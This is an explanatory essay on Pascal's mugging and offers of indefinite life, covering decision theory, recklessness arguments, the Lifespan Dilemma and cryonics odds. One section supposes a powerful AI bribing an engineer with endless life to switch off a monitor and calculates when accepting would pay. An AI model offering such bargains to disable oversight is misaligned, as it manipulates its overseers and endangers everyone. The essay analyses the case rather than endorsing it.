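# Offers of Indefinite Life as a Form of Pascal's Mugging

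## What Pascal's mugging is and how an offer of endless life fits it

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger asks for something modest, such as the contents of a wallet, and makes a promise or threat so large that even a tiny chance that it is true seems to justify paying. Most people would refuse, but a standard theory of rational choice appears to imply that they should pay.

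In some versions the stranger threatens an astronomical number of other people. The stranger can also promise to extend the listener's life by centuries or far longer, through medicine, preservation of the body, or copying the mind to a computer. A promise of longer life in return for something the listener can do now is a survival offer. Such offers have been part of the subject from the start, because the prize in Pascal's wager, after which the mugging is named, is eternal life.

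### Expected value and utility

The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* illustrates this with a coin toss that costs a dollar to enter and pays three dollars on heads and nothing on tails. The player ends up two dollars ahead half the time and one dollar behind the other half, so the expected value of playing is (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2), or half a dollar. An expected-value reasoner is someone who tries to choose the option with the highest expected value, even when the probabilities are very small. Such a person will play, because staying out is worth zero.

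Many outcomes have no price in dollars, so decision theorists use a utility function, a numerical scale of how good outcomes are for the chooser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who sees a 60% chance of rain. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three numbers are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. The choice depends on the spacing of the numbers as well as their order. Someone weighing a survival offer therefore needs to know how much better a thousand years of life would be than a hundred,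 not just that it would be better.

Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that each further unit of money is worth less to a person who already has a lot of it. A rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance at 20,000, but a pauper cannot. On Bernoulli's scale, every doubling adds the same amount of value, so going from $2 to $4 counts for as much as going from $512 to $1,024, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains. The scale has no upper limit, because enough doublings will exceed any number.

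A utility function is bounded if no outcome can have a utility above some fixed number, and unbounded otherwise. Suppose one person counts every happy year as 1. This utility function is unbounded, so even a one-in-a-million chance of a longer life can be worth any amount if the promised life is long enough. Suppose another person counts the first extra century of life as 50, the second as 25, the third as 12.5, and so on. This person always prefers a longer life to a shorter one, but the total never reaches 100, so a one-in-a-million chance of living forever is worth at most 0.0001.

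Whether rational people may have unbounded utilities is an old dispute. In the St. Petersburg game, which Nicolas Bernoulli described in 1713, a coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize is 2 if that happens on the first toss, and it doubles with each additional toss. Each possible outcome adds 1 to the expected value (1/2 × 2, then 1/4 × 4, and so on), so the total is infinite. Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic scale makes the expected utility finite when the prizes are money, but it is infinite again when they are units of utility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rivals to expected utility (2022) notes. Karl Menger argued in 1934 that the only solution is an upper limit on utility. Many decision theorists have since agreed that unbounded utilities are irrational, according to *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), while others have kept them and looked for new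 ways to rank such gambles.

### Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in his notes that a person unsure whether God exists should wager that he does. He first considers a gamble in which you stake your one life at even odds. If the prize is two lives, the gamble is worth 1/2 × 2 = 1 life, the same as the stake, and you may play or not. If the prize is three lives, the gamble is worth 1.5 lives, and Pascal thinks you would be imprudent to refuse. In the wager on God, the prize is an eternity of happy life.

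An infinite prize has an infinite expected value at any probability above zero. Let p be the probability that God exists, and let f be the finite value of wagering for him if he doesn't. Wagering for God then has an expected value of (∞ × p) + f × (1 − p), which is infinite whether p is one half or one in a million. In the usual reconstruction, wagering against God has only a finite expected value. The argument therefore applies to anyone who accepts its table of rewards, unless they set p at exactly zero.

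Several of the best-known replies to Pascal's wager target the infinite reward. One is that rival gods could offer the same reward on conflicting terms; Diderot remarked that an imam could argue the same way. Another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Antony Duff and Alan Hájek, is that half of infinity is still infinity. A person who tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads has the same infinite expected value as one who wagers outright. So does a person who goes out for a hamburger, provided there is some chance of ending up a believer anyway. If every action has infinite expected value, the calculation gives no reason to choose one over another.

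### From an infinite reward to a finite threat

These replies are much weaker when the stakes are finite, as they are in *Pascal's Mugging*, a 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Each ^ stands for an arrow in a notation for very large numbers, and each added arrow makes the number grow far faster. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, all of them 3s, about 7.6 trillion layers high. The number in the threat has four arrows and is far larger still.

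Yudkowsky was concerned with Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that assigns lower starting probabilities to hypotheses that need longer computer programs to express. A very short program can express an enormous number. If adding an arrow to 3^^^^3 lengthened the program by ten bits, the starting probability would fall by a factor of about a thousand, while the number of threatened people would grow by a factor too large to write out. Yudkowsky gives the example of a probability with as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible has letters. Multiplying it by 3^^^^3 still gives roughly 3^^^^3.

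Finite stakes also weaken the objection that rival gods might offer opposing rewards. Infinite rewards are all the same size, so one can argue that they cancel, but finite rewards cancel only if the opposing probabilities match exactly. Any slight mismatch, multiplied by 3^^^^3, will dominate the decision. Yudkowsky observes that 3^^^^3 years on a cloud is a more daunting thought than eternal life in heaven, because "infinity" is featureless.

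Yudkowsky imagined an AI as the victim, since a program built to follow the calculation might act on a threat that a person would dismiss. He had no solution, and wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay the five dollars.

### Bostrom's dialogue

The philosopher Nick Bostrom replaced the threat with a promise of extra life. In his *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a three-page dialogue that credits Yudkowsky with the name, a mugger who has forgotten his gun stops Pascal in an alley and asks for his wallet, promising to bring back double its value tomorrow. Pascal declines, and declines again when the mugger offers ten times the value.

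The mugger then asks how likely he is to keep his word. Pascal guesses 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. The wallet holds 10 livres, and Pascal reasonably replies that while there might be a 1-in-1,000 chance of seeing 100 livres tomorrow, the chance of seeing 20,000 is much lower. He doubts that the man has that much money. Pascal's confidence in the promise shrinks as it grows, so he keeps his wallet.

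So the mugger offers happiness instead, claiming to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension with magical powers to grant any finite amount of it. Pascal puts the probability of such powers at one in a quadrillion. The mugger then asks how likely it is that he has the powers and will also use them to keep any promise he makes that night, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. This answer gives up the defence that had just protected him, because he has committed to one probability for promises of every size before hearing the offer.

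Pascal values the contents of his wallet at one happy day. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal exactly fair, because 10 quadrillion days at one chance in 10 quadrillion are worth one day. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, so Pascal's expected return is 100 happy days, or 99 after subtracting the one he gives up. The promised span is about 2.7 quadrillion years, some 200,000 times the age of the universe. Pascal admits that he has doubts about infinite values, but the mugger assures him that nothing in the offer is infinite, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

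The same calculation gives the break-even probability of delivery, at which accepting and refusing have equal expected value. If the payment is worth c, the promised reward is worth V, and refusing brings neither gain nor loss, the break-even probability is c/V, which here is one in 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal's own estimate is a hundred times higher, so he pays. The coin-tossing reply to the wager does not help him, because tossing a coin over whether to pay would halve his expected gain to 49.5 days.

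### What Pascal concedes

Pascal is easy to exploit because of what he accepts before the bargaining over magic begins. He says his utility function is unbounded and that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000. He says he does not believe in risk aversion, so he gives no extra weight to the chance of getting nothing. He also does not discount the future, so a happy day a trillion years from now counts as much as one next week.

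Each defence that philosophers have proposed either withdraws one of these concessions or disputes the probability. One sets a ceiling on the value of extra life, so the mugger can't make up for a low probability by promising a longer life. Another, probability discounting, treats probabilities below some threshold as zero, whereas Pascal gave every chance its full weight. Other philosophers keep the decision rule and argue that one in 10 quadrillion is far too high, or that the estimate should fall as the promise grows, as it did when the mugger was offering cash.

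At a steady discount rate of 1% a year, even an endless life is worth no more than 100 years at today's value. Bostrom's mugger could avoid this by promising a vast amount of happiness tomorrow, and he remarks that he does not strictly need Pascal to reject discounting or risk aversion. An offer of survival can't do this as easily, because most of the extra life lies far in the future.

One can also accept the mugger's reasoning. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it favors trading any sure good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. Two puzzles about lifespans, the devil's tickets and the Lifespan Dilemma, lead toward such a trade through a series of smaller ones.

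### An engineer and an AI

The AI version of the mugging doesn't depend on magic. Suppose an engineer helps run the systems that monitor a powerful AI model. The model tells the engineer that it expects to win power within a few years, and asks the engineer to switch off a monitor now. In return, it promises the engineer indefinite life once it has power, through medicine that halts ageing or a copy of the engineer's mind.

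The engineer gets the promised life only if the AI wins, can extend life, and keeps its word to somebody it no longer needs. The last condition is in doubt, since Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligent AI would have no practical reason to honour such a deal. The engineer's position also differs from Pascal's in that switching off a monitor may help the AI to win, while giving up a wallet does nothing to create an Operator of the Seventh Dimension.

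What the engineer should do depends heavily on the stakes. The table below uses a million extra happy years as a finite stand-in for indefinite life and assumes that refusing brings no extra life. The values in the middle column are illustrative.

| What the engineer stakes | Assumed worth to the engineer | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| A small sum of money | 1 happy day | about 1 in 365 million |
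| A career | 5 happy years | 1 in 200,000 |
| All remaining years of life | 40 happy years | about 1 in 25,000 |

On this arithmetic, an engineer who puts the chance of delivery at 1 in 100,000 should risk the money and the career but not the remaining 40 years of life. The AI can change that answer by promising more years. A promise of a billion years lowers every break-even probability a thousandfold, and an engineer with an unbounded utility function has no fixed point at which to start refusing larger promises.

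The table leaves out other people's safety because the engineer might be purely selfish and not count it. Suppose the engineer gives everyone's years equal weight, and about eight billion people have 40 good years left on average, or 320 billion years in total. If switching off the monitor raises the chance that they all die by more than about 1 in 320,000, the expected loss is greater than a million years, and the engineer should refuse even if delivery were certain.

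A large enough promise can overturn that refusal. If the AI promises a quadrillion years and the chance of delivery is 1 in 1,000, the expected gain is a trillion years, about three times the years of life that people now alive stand to lose. An engineer who adds up happy years with no ceiling would have to accept the trade, unless those people could also have had very long lives. The sum also leaves out consent. The engineer may risk their own savings and career, but the eight billion people whose lives are at stake have not agreed to the trade.

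## The case for taking the offer at its expected value

Giving up a wallet for one chance in 10 quadrillion of a very long life looks foolish. The strongest argument for doing so starts with a trade that almost anyone would accept and repeats it until the odds are even worse than the mugger's.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas imagine a person on their deathbed. There is no afterlife, but God gives the person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. The person accepts, and the devil offers 100 years with probability 0.999^2, or about 0.998. Each further trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After an hour and 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

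| Trades accepted | Happy years promised | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | about 90% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | about 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 1 in 5 × 10^21 |

Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so a person who counts every happy year equally will accept all of them. Most people would want to stop somewhere, but it is hard to say why any single trade is a bad one. People routinely accept small risks of death for much smaller rewards. Francis's *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paper, gives the example of walking to the shops despite the traffic, since it would be unreasonably timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper. But it would be reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party to celebrate winning tomorrow's lottery.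 The first of the devil's trades carries a risk like that of the walk, but someone who keeps accepting them ends up taking a risk far worse than the loan.

### Timid, reckless or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking gambles has at least one of three unattractive properties, and the story illustrates this result.

- **Reckless.** For any finite payoff x, however good, and any probability p above zero, there is a finite payoff y such that y with probability p is better than x for sure. On such a theory, a certain 100 years of life is worse than a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast lifespan, with immediate death otherwise.
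- **Timid.** There is some payoff x, and some pair of nearly equal probabilities, such that no finite increase in the payoff makes up for the drop from the higher probability to the lower. This must hold however strictly one defines "nearly equal".
- **Non-transitive.** There are gambles A, B and C such that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

To prove this, take a theory that is neither timid nor non-transitive, and show that it must be reckless:

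1. Because the theory is not timid, there is some standard of "nearly equal" on which a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a small drop in probability. Suppose that a drop of 0.1% counts as small.
2. Start with x years for sure. Some longer lifespan, x1, is better than this at probability 0.999.
3. Some still longer lifespan, x2, is better at probability 0.999^2 than x1 was at 0.999. Continue in this way until the probability has fallen to the chosen p, making the last drop smaller if necessary.
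4. Each gamble is better than the one before, so by transitivity the last is better than the first. Some finite lifespan at probability p is therefore better than x years for sure. Since x and p could have been anything, the theory is reckless.

With drops of 0.1%, it takes about 27,600 trades to get from certainty to one chance in a trillion. Beckstead and Thomas require any standard of closeness to include an interval on both sides of each probability. This prevents the permitted drops from shrinking so that the probability approaches a threshold but never passes it. Once the series is near enough to the threshold, one small drop reaches it and another goes below it.

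The proof doesn't rely on expected value, so it also applies to people who don't reason that way. For those who do, whether they are reckless or timid depends on whether value has a ceiling. If it has none, then for any probability p there is a payoff more than 1/p times as valuable as the sure thing, which makes the gamble better. If value does have a ceiling, the theory is timid, and accepting at least one of the devil's trades is a mistake.

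Ordinary caution about risk does not remove the case for taking the offer. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, a cautious person shrinks the probability of a good outcome before multiplying it by the outcome's utility. If someone squares every probability, one chance in a million counts as one in a trillion. The mugger then has to offer a million times as much value, which he can do if utility has no ceiling. Pascal's lack of risk aversion in Bostrom's dialogue therefore meant that a smaller offer could persuade him, but a large enough offer would also persuade a risk-averse Pascal with unbounded utility.

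Giving up transitivity leaves a chooser open to money pumps, which are series of trades that are each acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Beckstead and Thomas say little about the option of giving it up, but they do think their results give people a fair reason to take it more seriously.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) responds to the deathbed story by arguing that people may set formal decision theory aside, without being irrational, when it leads to paradox. The dying person would then not have to rank all 50,000 tickets, but would still have to answer each of the devil's offers and would need some other way to decide when to stop.

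### The Lifespan Dilemma

Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma* (2009) presents a harsher version of the puzzle. You have an 80% chance of living for 10^(10^10) years, a number with ten billion zeros, and a 20% chance of dying within the hour. For a penny, a salesman will increase the lifespan to 10^(10^(10^10)) years while lowering your chance of getting it by one millionth of its value, to 79.99992%. He then offers the same kind of trade again for free.

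After about 2.3 billion trades, Yudkowsky's customer has a 1 in 10^1000 chance of surviving the hour. The promised lifespan is an exponential tower of about 2.3 billion 10s. The salesman then offers to restore the original gamble for another penny. The customer gladly pays, and has now spent two cents to end up with the same gamble as at the start.

The devil multiplies the years by 10, but this salesman turns the old lifespan into an exponent. The difference matters to anyone who values each additional year less than the last. Suppose someone values a lifespan at the base-10 logarithm of its length in years, much as Daniel Bernoulli valued money. The devil's ticket after n trades is then worth n × 0.999^n, which stops rising after 999 trades. This person would stop there, with a 37% chance of living 10^999 years. The salesman's first offer would still tempt them, because it raises the logarithm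 from 10 billion to 10^(10 billion). Someone whose scale flattened out faster could resist that offer, but the salesman could then use faster-growing functions. A person who maximises expected utility can resist all such offers only if there is a ceiling on the value they give to a lifespan.

Many people would prefer to keep the 80% chance and refuse the final gamble. To do so consistently, they must refuse at least one of the 2.3 billion trades, because if every trade were an improvement, transitivity would make the last gamble better than the first. Refusing a trade means turning down an exponentially longer life to keep at most 0.00008 percentage points of probability. No trade stands out as the one to refuse, and one commenter on the post suggested refusing an arbitrary one, on the grounds that human motives do not form a consistent whole.

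If someone returns to the start, the salesman next offers a far larger increase in lifespan in exchange for reducing the probability by only one part in ten billion. Anyone who thought the original first step was reasonable has even more reason to take this one.

The dilemma also assumes that the extra years stay good. Another commenter imagined asking for the right to die if life became unbearable. If the customer had even a one-in-a-billion chance of using that right in each ten billion years, the average lifespan would fall to about 10^19 years, a tiny fraction of the lifespan on offer. To deliver the full term, the salesman would have to forbid suicide or alter the customer's mind to remove the wish for it.

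Yudkowsky built the dilemma from an argument by Wei Dai, who meant it as an objection to unbounded utility. Dai pointed out that someone with unbounded utility in lifespan should trade an 80% chance of a very long life for a 1-in-3^^^3 chance of a sufficiently longer one. The LessWrong wiki entry *Lifespan Dilemma* presents the result as a counterintuitive consequence of maximising unbounded expected utility. Yudkowsky did not endorse taking the final gamble. He wrote that some other puzzles about large numbers had obvious answers, but that this one confused him and his intuitions became stranger the more he pressed them.

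### Wilkinson's defence of recklessness

Some philosophers accept the conclusion. In *In Defense of Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2022) considers a donor with $2,000 to give. Spending it on malaria bednets would certainly save one life. Spending it on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson thinks the research is the better choice however small the chance, and that the same holds for a large enough finite number of lives. He argues for this without assuming that expected value is the right rule.

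Most people find this verdict absurd, but Wilkinson argues that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance. In another, many people rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. Beckstead and Thomas add that people offered an enormous prize in real life would reasonably suspect a trick or a hallucination, and that this suspicion may affect their judgement of imaginary cases where the odds are known. These are good reasons to distrust a gut reaction, but the studies concern risks of about 1%, and a person could correct those errors and still balk at one chance in 10^21.

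Wilkinson also argues that anyone who rejects recklessness must treat bets differently even when they differ only in scale. His argument concerns moral value, but it can be restated in years of life. Suppose you would never swap 40 certain years for a one-in-a-billion chance of a longer life, however long, but you would swap one certain hour for the same chance of some large enough prize. If we multiply both the hour and the prize by about 350,000, the sure thing becomes 40 years and you refuse the swap, even though the odds and proportions are the same.

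If you would not give up even a second, you have a different problem. Somewhere between one in a billion and certainty, there must be two probabilities, as close together as you like, where you would consider one second of life at the higher probability at least as good as 10^(10^10) years at the lower. Wilkinson finds both results more absurd than recklessness.

The reversal is easier to accept in a choice about one's own life than in a choice about charity. Wilkinson accepts that a hundredth apple can be worth less than the first, but not that a hundredth unit of moral value can, because units of value are by definition worth the same. A person's ten-thousandth year of life, like the hundredth apple, might be worth less than the first.

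### Galaxies, ancient India and Russell's assessment

Two further arguments begin from the idea that events you cannot affect should not change your choice. In Beckstead and Thomas's version, Option A creates a billion happy lives if an event with a 10% probability occurs. Option B creates a thousand happy lives if a different event, with a 0.1% probability, occurs. Option A is clearly better because it gives a higher chance of more lives. Now suppose there is also a distant galaxy that neither option affects, and that it contains a thousand happy lives only if the 10% event occurs.

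| | 10% event | 0.1% event | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1,000,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Option B | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Distant galaxy | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total with Option A | 1,000,001,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total with Option B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

If we count the lives in the distant galaxy, Option A gives a 10% chance of slightly more than a billion lives, and Option B gives a 10.1% chance of a thousand. If the galaxy is irrelevant to the ranking, Option A is still better, so a large increase in the payoff makes up for a small drop in its probability. The devil offers the same kind of trade, and accepting a long enough series of these trades leads to recklessness. A timid theory must therefore let the galaxy change the ranking in some cases.

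Russell (2021) shows in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that the principle behind this argument, separability, conflicts with stochastic dominance, which few decision theorists dispute. Separability is the principle that adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes which is better. According to stochastic dominance, one gamble is better than another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level.

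In Russell's proof, lottery W is the St. Petersburg game with happy lives as prizes (2, 4, 8, and so on). Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities, but every prize is one life smaller (1, 3, 7, and so on). Stochastic dominance implies that W is better than both X and Y. Separability then implies that W here and W in a distant galaxy are together better than X here and Y there.

Russell then links the lotteries with a coin toss. On heads, X gives one life and Y gives 2W − 1. On tails, they swap. Each lottery still has the probabilities stated above, but together they always give 1 + (2W − 1) = 2W lives. The two copies of W give the same total, so separability would make an outcome better than itself.

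A defender of the galaxy argument can restrict separability to gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. The restricted principle is consistent and still supports recklessness. Russell objects that the reason for believing it, that distant events are irrelevant, seems to support the unrestricted principle just as well.

Wilkinson's version is about ancient India. The total value of the world includes whatever happened in the Indus Valley civilisation, about which historians know little. Suppose you are so uncertain about this that you give some chance to extremely good and extremely bad histories. A modest sure gain will lift the world above a given level of value only if the world would otherwise fall just short of it, which is very unlikely. A gamble on a vast prize can lift it from much further below. With the right spread of uncertainty, the gamble is more likely than the sure gain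 to reach any given level, so by stochastic dominance you should prefer it.

Suppose you reject recklessness, and you would consider the gamble no better than the sure gain if you knew exactly what had happened in the Indus Valley. You would then have to prefer the gamble today, while knowing that years of archaeology would change your mind whatever the findings. Wilkinson regards this as deeply irrational.

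Russell replies that reckless people face the same problem. The argument assumes that if one option is no better than another whatever the answer to a question, then it is no better before you know the answer. Russell proves that this assumption, combined with stochastic dominance, rules out recklessness. A weaker version, limited to questions with finitely many answers, is compatible with recklessness and, with some further assumptions, even implies recklessness about gains or the corresponding attitude to losses. Russell thinks it is too early to be confident in any of the surviving views, and the same caution seems right for anyone who would stake their life on one.

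### Doubt about value, and living only once

Beckstead and Thomas give another argument for people who suspect that value has a ceiling but are not sure. Suppose you are 99% confident that extra life can never be worth more than 100 units, and 1% confident that every happy year is worth one unit. If you average over theories of value as you would over other uncertainties, a promise of a trillion years is worth at least ten billion units to you, and that value grows without limit as the promised life gets longer.

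The general argument uses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If your preferences follow expected utility, and you respect any ranking on which all the theories you take seriously agree, then your utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. If one of those functions has no upper limit, the sum has none either. Beckstead and Thomas recognise that one might treat this as an objection to averaging over theories. One alternative is to follow only the theory you find most credible.

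Wilkinson acknowledges a weak point in the case for recklessness, particularly for survival offers. People often justify expected value on the grounds that if you take the same bet enough times, your average result will almost certainly be close to it. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once and make relatively few choices. You would need about 5 × 10^21 copies of the devil's last ticket to expect even one to work, but you would be offered it only once, on your deathbed.

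Wilkinson grants that this looks like a good reason to reject such gambles in choices about one's own life. He defends recklessness for moral choices, where countless people make separate decisions and even very unlikely gambles will eventually succeed. So an engineer tempted by an AI's promise of endless life can't rely on Wilkinson's defence if the motive is purely selfish. The devil's tickets are still a problem, because the proof behind them applies to selfish choices too.

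### What recklessness costs

Reckless people have to accept that a gamble can be better than every one of its possible results. Such a gamble can be built from a series of lifespans that starts with one year. For a reckless person, a 1/2 chance of some longer lifespan is better than a sure year, a 1/4 chance of some still longer one is better than the second lifespan for sure, and so on. If every year counts equally, the series could begin as follows.

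| Chance | Years of life | Expected years from this prize alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3 | 1.5 (more than 1) |
| 1/4 | 13 | 3.25 (more than 3) |
| 1/8 | 105 | about 13.1 (more than 13) |
| 1/16 | 1,681 | about 105.1 (more than 105) |

A single gamble could combine the whole endless series of prizes. This gamble is at least as good as a 1/4 chance of 13 years and nothing otherwise, which is better than 3 years for sure. It is also at least as good as a 1/8 chance of 105 years and nothing otherwise, which is better than 13 years for sure. The pattern continues, so the gamble is better than any lifespan it can give you.

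Suppose you hold two independent gambles of this kind. You would rather play the second than keep whatever the first gives you. It seems to follow that the second is better than the first, but they are identical. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory must give up one of two principles. The first is that if a gamble is better than every possible outcome of another, it is better than that other gamble. The second is that if a gamble turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, it is at least as good. The second principle seems even harder to give up than the first. Theories with a ceiling on value can keep both.

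Recklessness also brings back the infinite rewards that the finite mugging was supposed to avoid. For any sure lifespan and any tiny probability, a reckless person prefers that probability of some vast but finite lifespan to the sure one. Living forever is better than living for a vast but finite time, so the same probability of living forever is also better than the sure lifespan. A reckless person should therefore give up a guaranteed billion years for a one-in-a-trillion chance of an endless life. With one further assumption, Beckstead and Thomas show that raising the chance of an infinite reward by any amount is worth more than any finite good. They also reject the reply to Pascal's wager that all chances of an infinite reward are equally good, on the grounds that a larger chance can turn out better and never turns out worse.

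Taking the offer at its expected value need not change much of what people do. They already have ordinary reasons to stay healthy, and doing so also improves their odds of living until someone discovers how to extend life indefinitely. But their reasons would change strangely. The main reason to avoid smoking would be to protect a tiny chance of infinite life, and the misery of lung cancer would hardly count.

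In some cases the choices would change as well. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation at the limits of technology that must divide its resources between creating an extremely good utopia and researching infinite rewards, which are in fact impossible. Reckless people would probably spend nearly everything on the research. Each failure would make them more certain that the research was hopeless, but they would continue unless they became completely certain.

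## The case that the chance is not tiny

In the puzzles, the devil's last ticket has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the mugger's promise has one in 10 quadrillion. A real offer of longer life may have much better odds. Some writers therefore think many survival offers are ordinary gambles, which people wrongly dismiss as muggings because the prize is so large.

### A large prize is not a small chance

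Yudkowsky named this mistake in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009). He had remarked that if an infinite future is possible, losing it would outweigh every finite mistake, and someone with him asked whether that was a form of Pascal's wager. People often ask the same about cryonics, which is storing a brain or whole body at very low temperature after legal death in the hope that later technology can revive the person. Supporters say a successful revival could bring a thousand extra years.

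Yudkowsky replies that the size of the reward was never what was wrong with Pascal's argument. In his view it fails because the Christian God is a very complicated hypothesis with a tiny probability, and because equally improbable gods would punish the same act of worship. A critic of cryonics would have to show that it shares these faults. Yudkowsky thinks that critics skip this work and reason roughly as follows:

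1. Cryonics promises a large payoff.
2. The argument for it would therefore work even with a tiny probability.
3. The probability is therefore tiny.
4. There is no point in thinking about it further.

The third step does not follow from the second, because an argument that would still work if the chance were one in a billion may concern a chance of one in twenty.

Yudkowsky regards the revival of cryonics patients as the default prediction from known neuroscience. He assumes that brains store memories the way scientists now think, that cryonics organisations survive, and that technology keeps advancing. A patient might wake in a dystopia that forbids death, but he considers this too exotic to cancel the good outcomes. Each assumption is open to doubt, and scientists disagree about whether cryonics could work, so his argument gives a reason to estimate the chance but doesn't show that it is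 high.

### Where a chance becomes too small

Yudkowsky does not recommend chasing every large prize. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), he says that people who build their lives around a 1-in-10,000 chance of an enormous reward will almost certainly fail. Such chances are common, and someone who panicked over each one would have no time to find a better one.

Yudkowsky also warns that people arrive at small numbers too easily. In the 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard tried to interest Enrico Fermi in nuclear chain reactions, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked why, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, and then said he meant ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Yudkowsky thinks Fermi had no physical grounds for an estimate as low as ten per cent, and suspects Fermi would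 have named a smaller figure if he had foreseen Rabi's reply.

One way to produce a low figure is to list many steps that must all succeed and leave out the other routes to the same result. A reader of the 2013 post used a list of this kind for cryonics, but still got a substantial number:

| Condition, given the ones above it | Reader's estimate |
|---|---|
| Preserving the brain's information preserves the mind | 95% |
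| Freezing keeps that information recoverable | 80% |
| A future society learns to recover it at reasonable cost | 30% |
| The provider keeps the patient frozen and someone chooses to revive them | 20% |
| All four | about 5% |

Another reader noticed that the estimate left out a condition that the person must die in a way that allows good preservation. A third had looked at causes of death and estimated that more than half of deaths in their own age group were sudden or destructive, falling to about 15% for people aged 45 to 54. Including this condition would roughly halve the estimate for a young adult. All these figures are guesses, but people take even a 2% chance seriously when it concerns their health.

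*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets a much lower threshold than Yudkowsky's. It treats one in 10 billion as a reasonable example of a Pascalian chance and one in 100 as clearly too high, and suggests one in a million as a cautious threshold above which to stop worrying about muggings. Pilots rehearse engine failures after take-off, although these cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Astronomers look for asteroids big enough to destroy civilisation, although the chance of one hitting Earth is between one in a million and one in 10 million per century. Most people think both precautions are sensible.

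A commenter on that post added that even smaller chances can be worth taking seriously if good evidence supports them. Airlines have records of millions of flights and astronomers have models of orbits, but nobody has records of AIs that gained power and then rewarded their helpers. An estimate of one in 100,000 that such a promise would be kept could therefore be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction, so the aviation example gives only limited support for accepting an AI's offer.

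### How long an indefinite life would last

If medicine stopped ageing, people would still die in accidents and from infections. If the risk of death is the same every year, the average remaining lifespan is 1 divided by that risk.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes a 0.07% yearly risk of death, about the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in developed countries. This gives an average lifespan of roughly 1,400 years. Gustafsson and Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*, use 0.13%, the rate for Americans aged 30 in 2019, and get about 770 years.

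| Yearly risk of death | Average lifespan | Half have died after | Chance of living 1,000 years | Chance of living 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13% | 770 years | 530 years | 27% | about 1 in 450,000 |
| 0.07% | 1,400 years | 990 years | 50% | about 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 690,000 years | 99.9% | 99% |

The averages could be too high or too low. Gustafsson and Kosonen's figure leaves out wars and global catastrophes, which would lower it. Bostrom calls his figure conservative, because a superintelligent AI could also prevent many accidents and diseases unrelated to ageing.

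These lifespans are far shorter than the ones in the puzzles. Even to someone who values every year equally, a one-in-a-million chance of 1,400 years of life is worth only about 12 hours. Pascal valued his wallet at one happy day, so at those odds he would refuse a mugger who could promise only an end to ageing.

### The break-even chance

The break-even probability is the value of the stake divided by the value of the prize, as it was for Pascal's wallet. For someone who stakes 40 remaining years on a chance at 1,400 years, and will die immediately if the gamble fails, it is 40/1,400, or about 2.9%.

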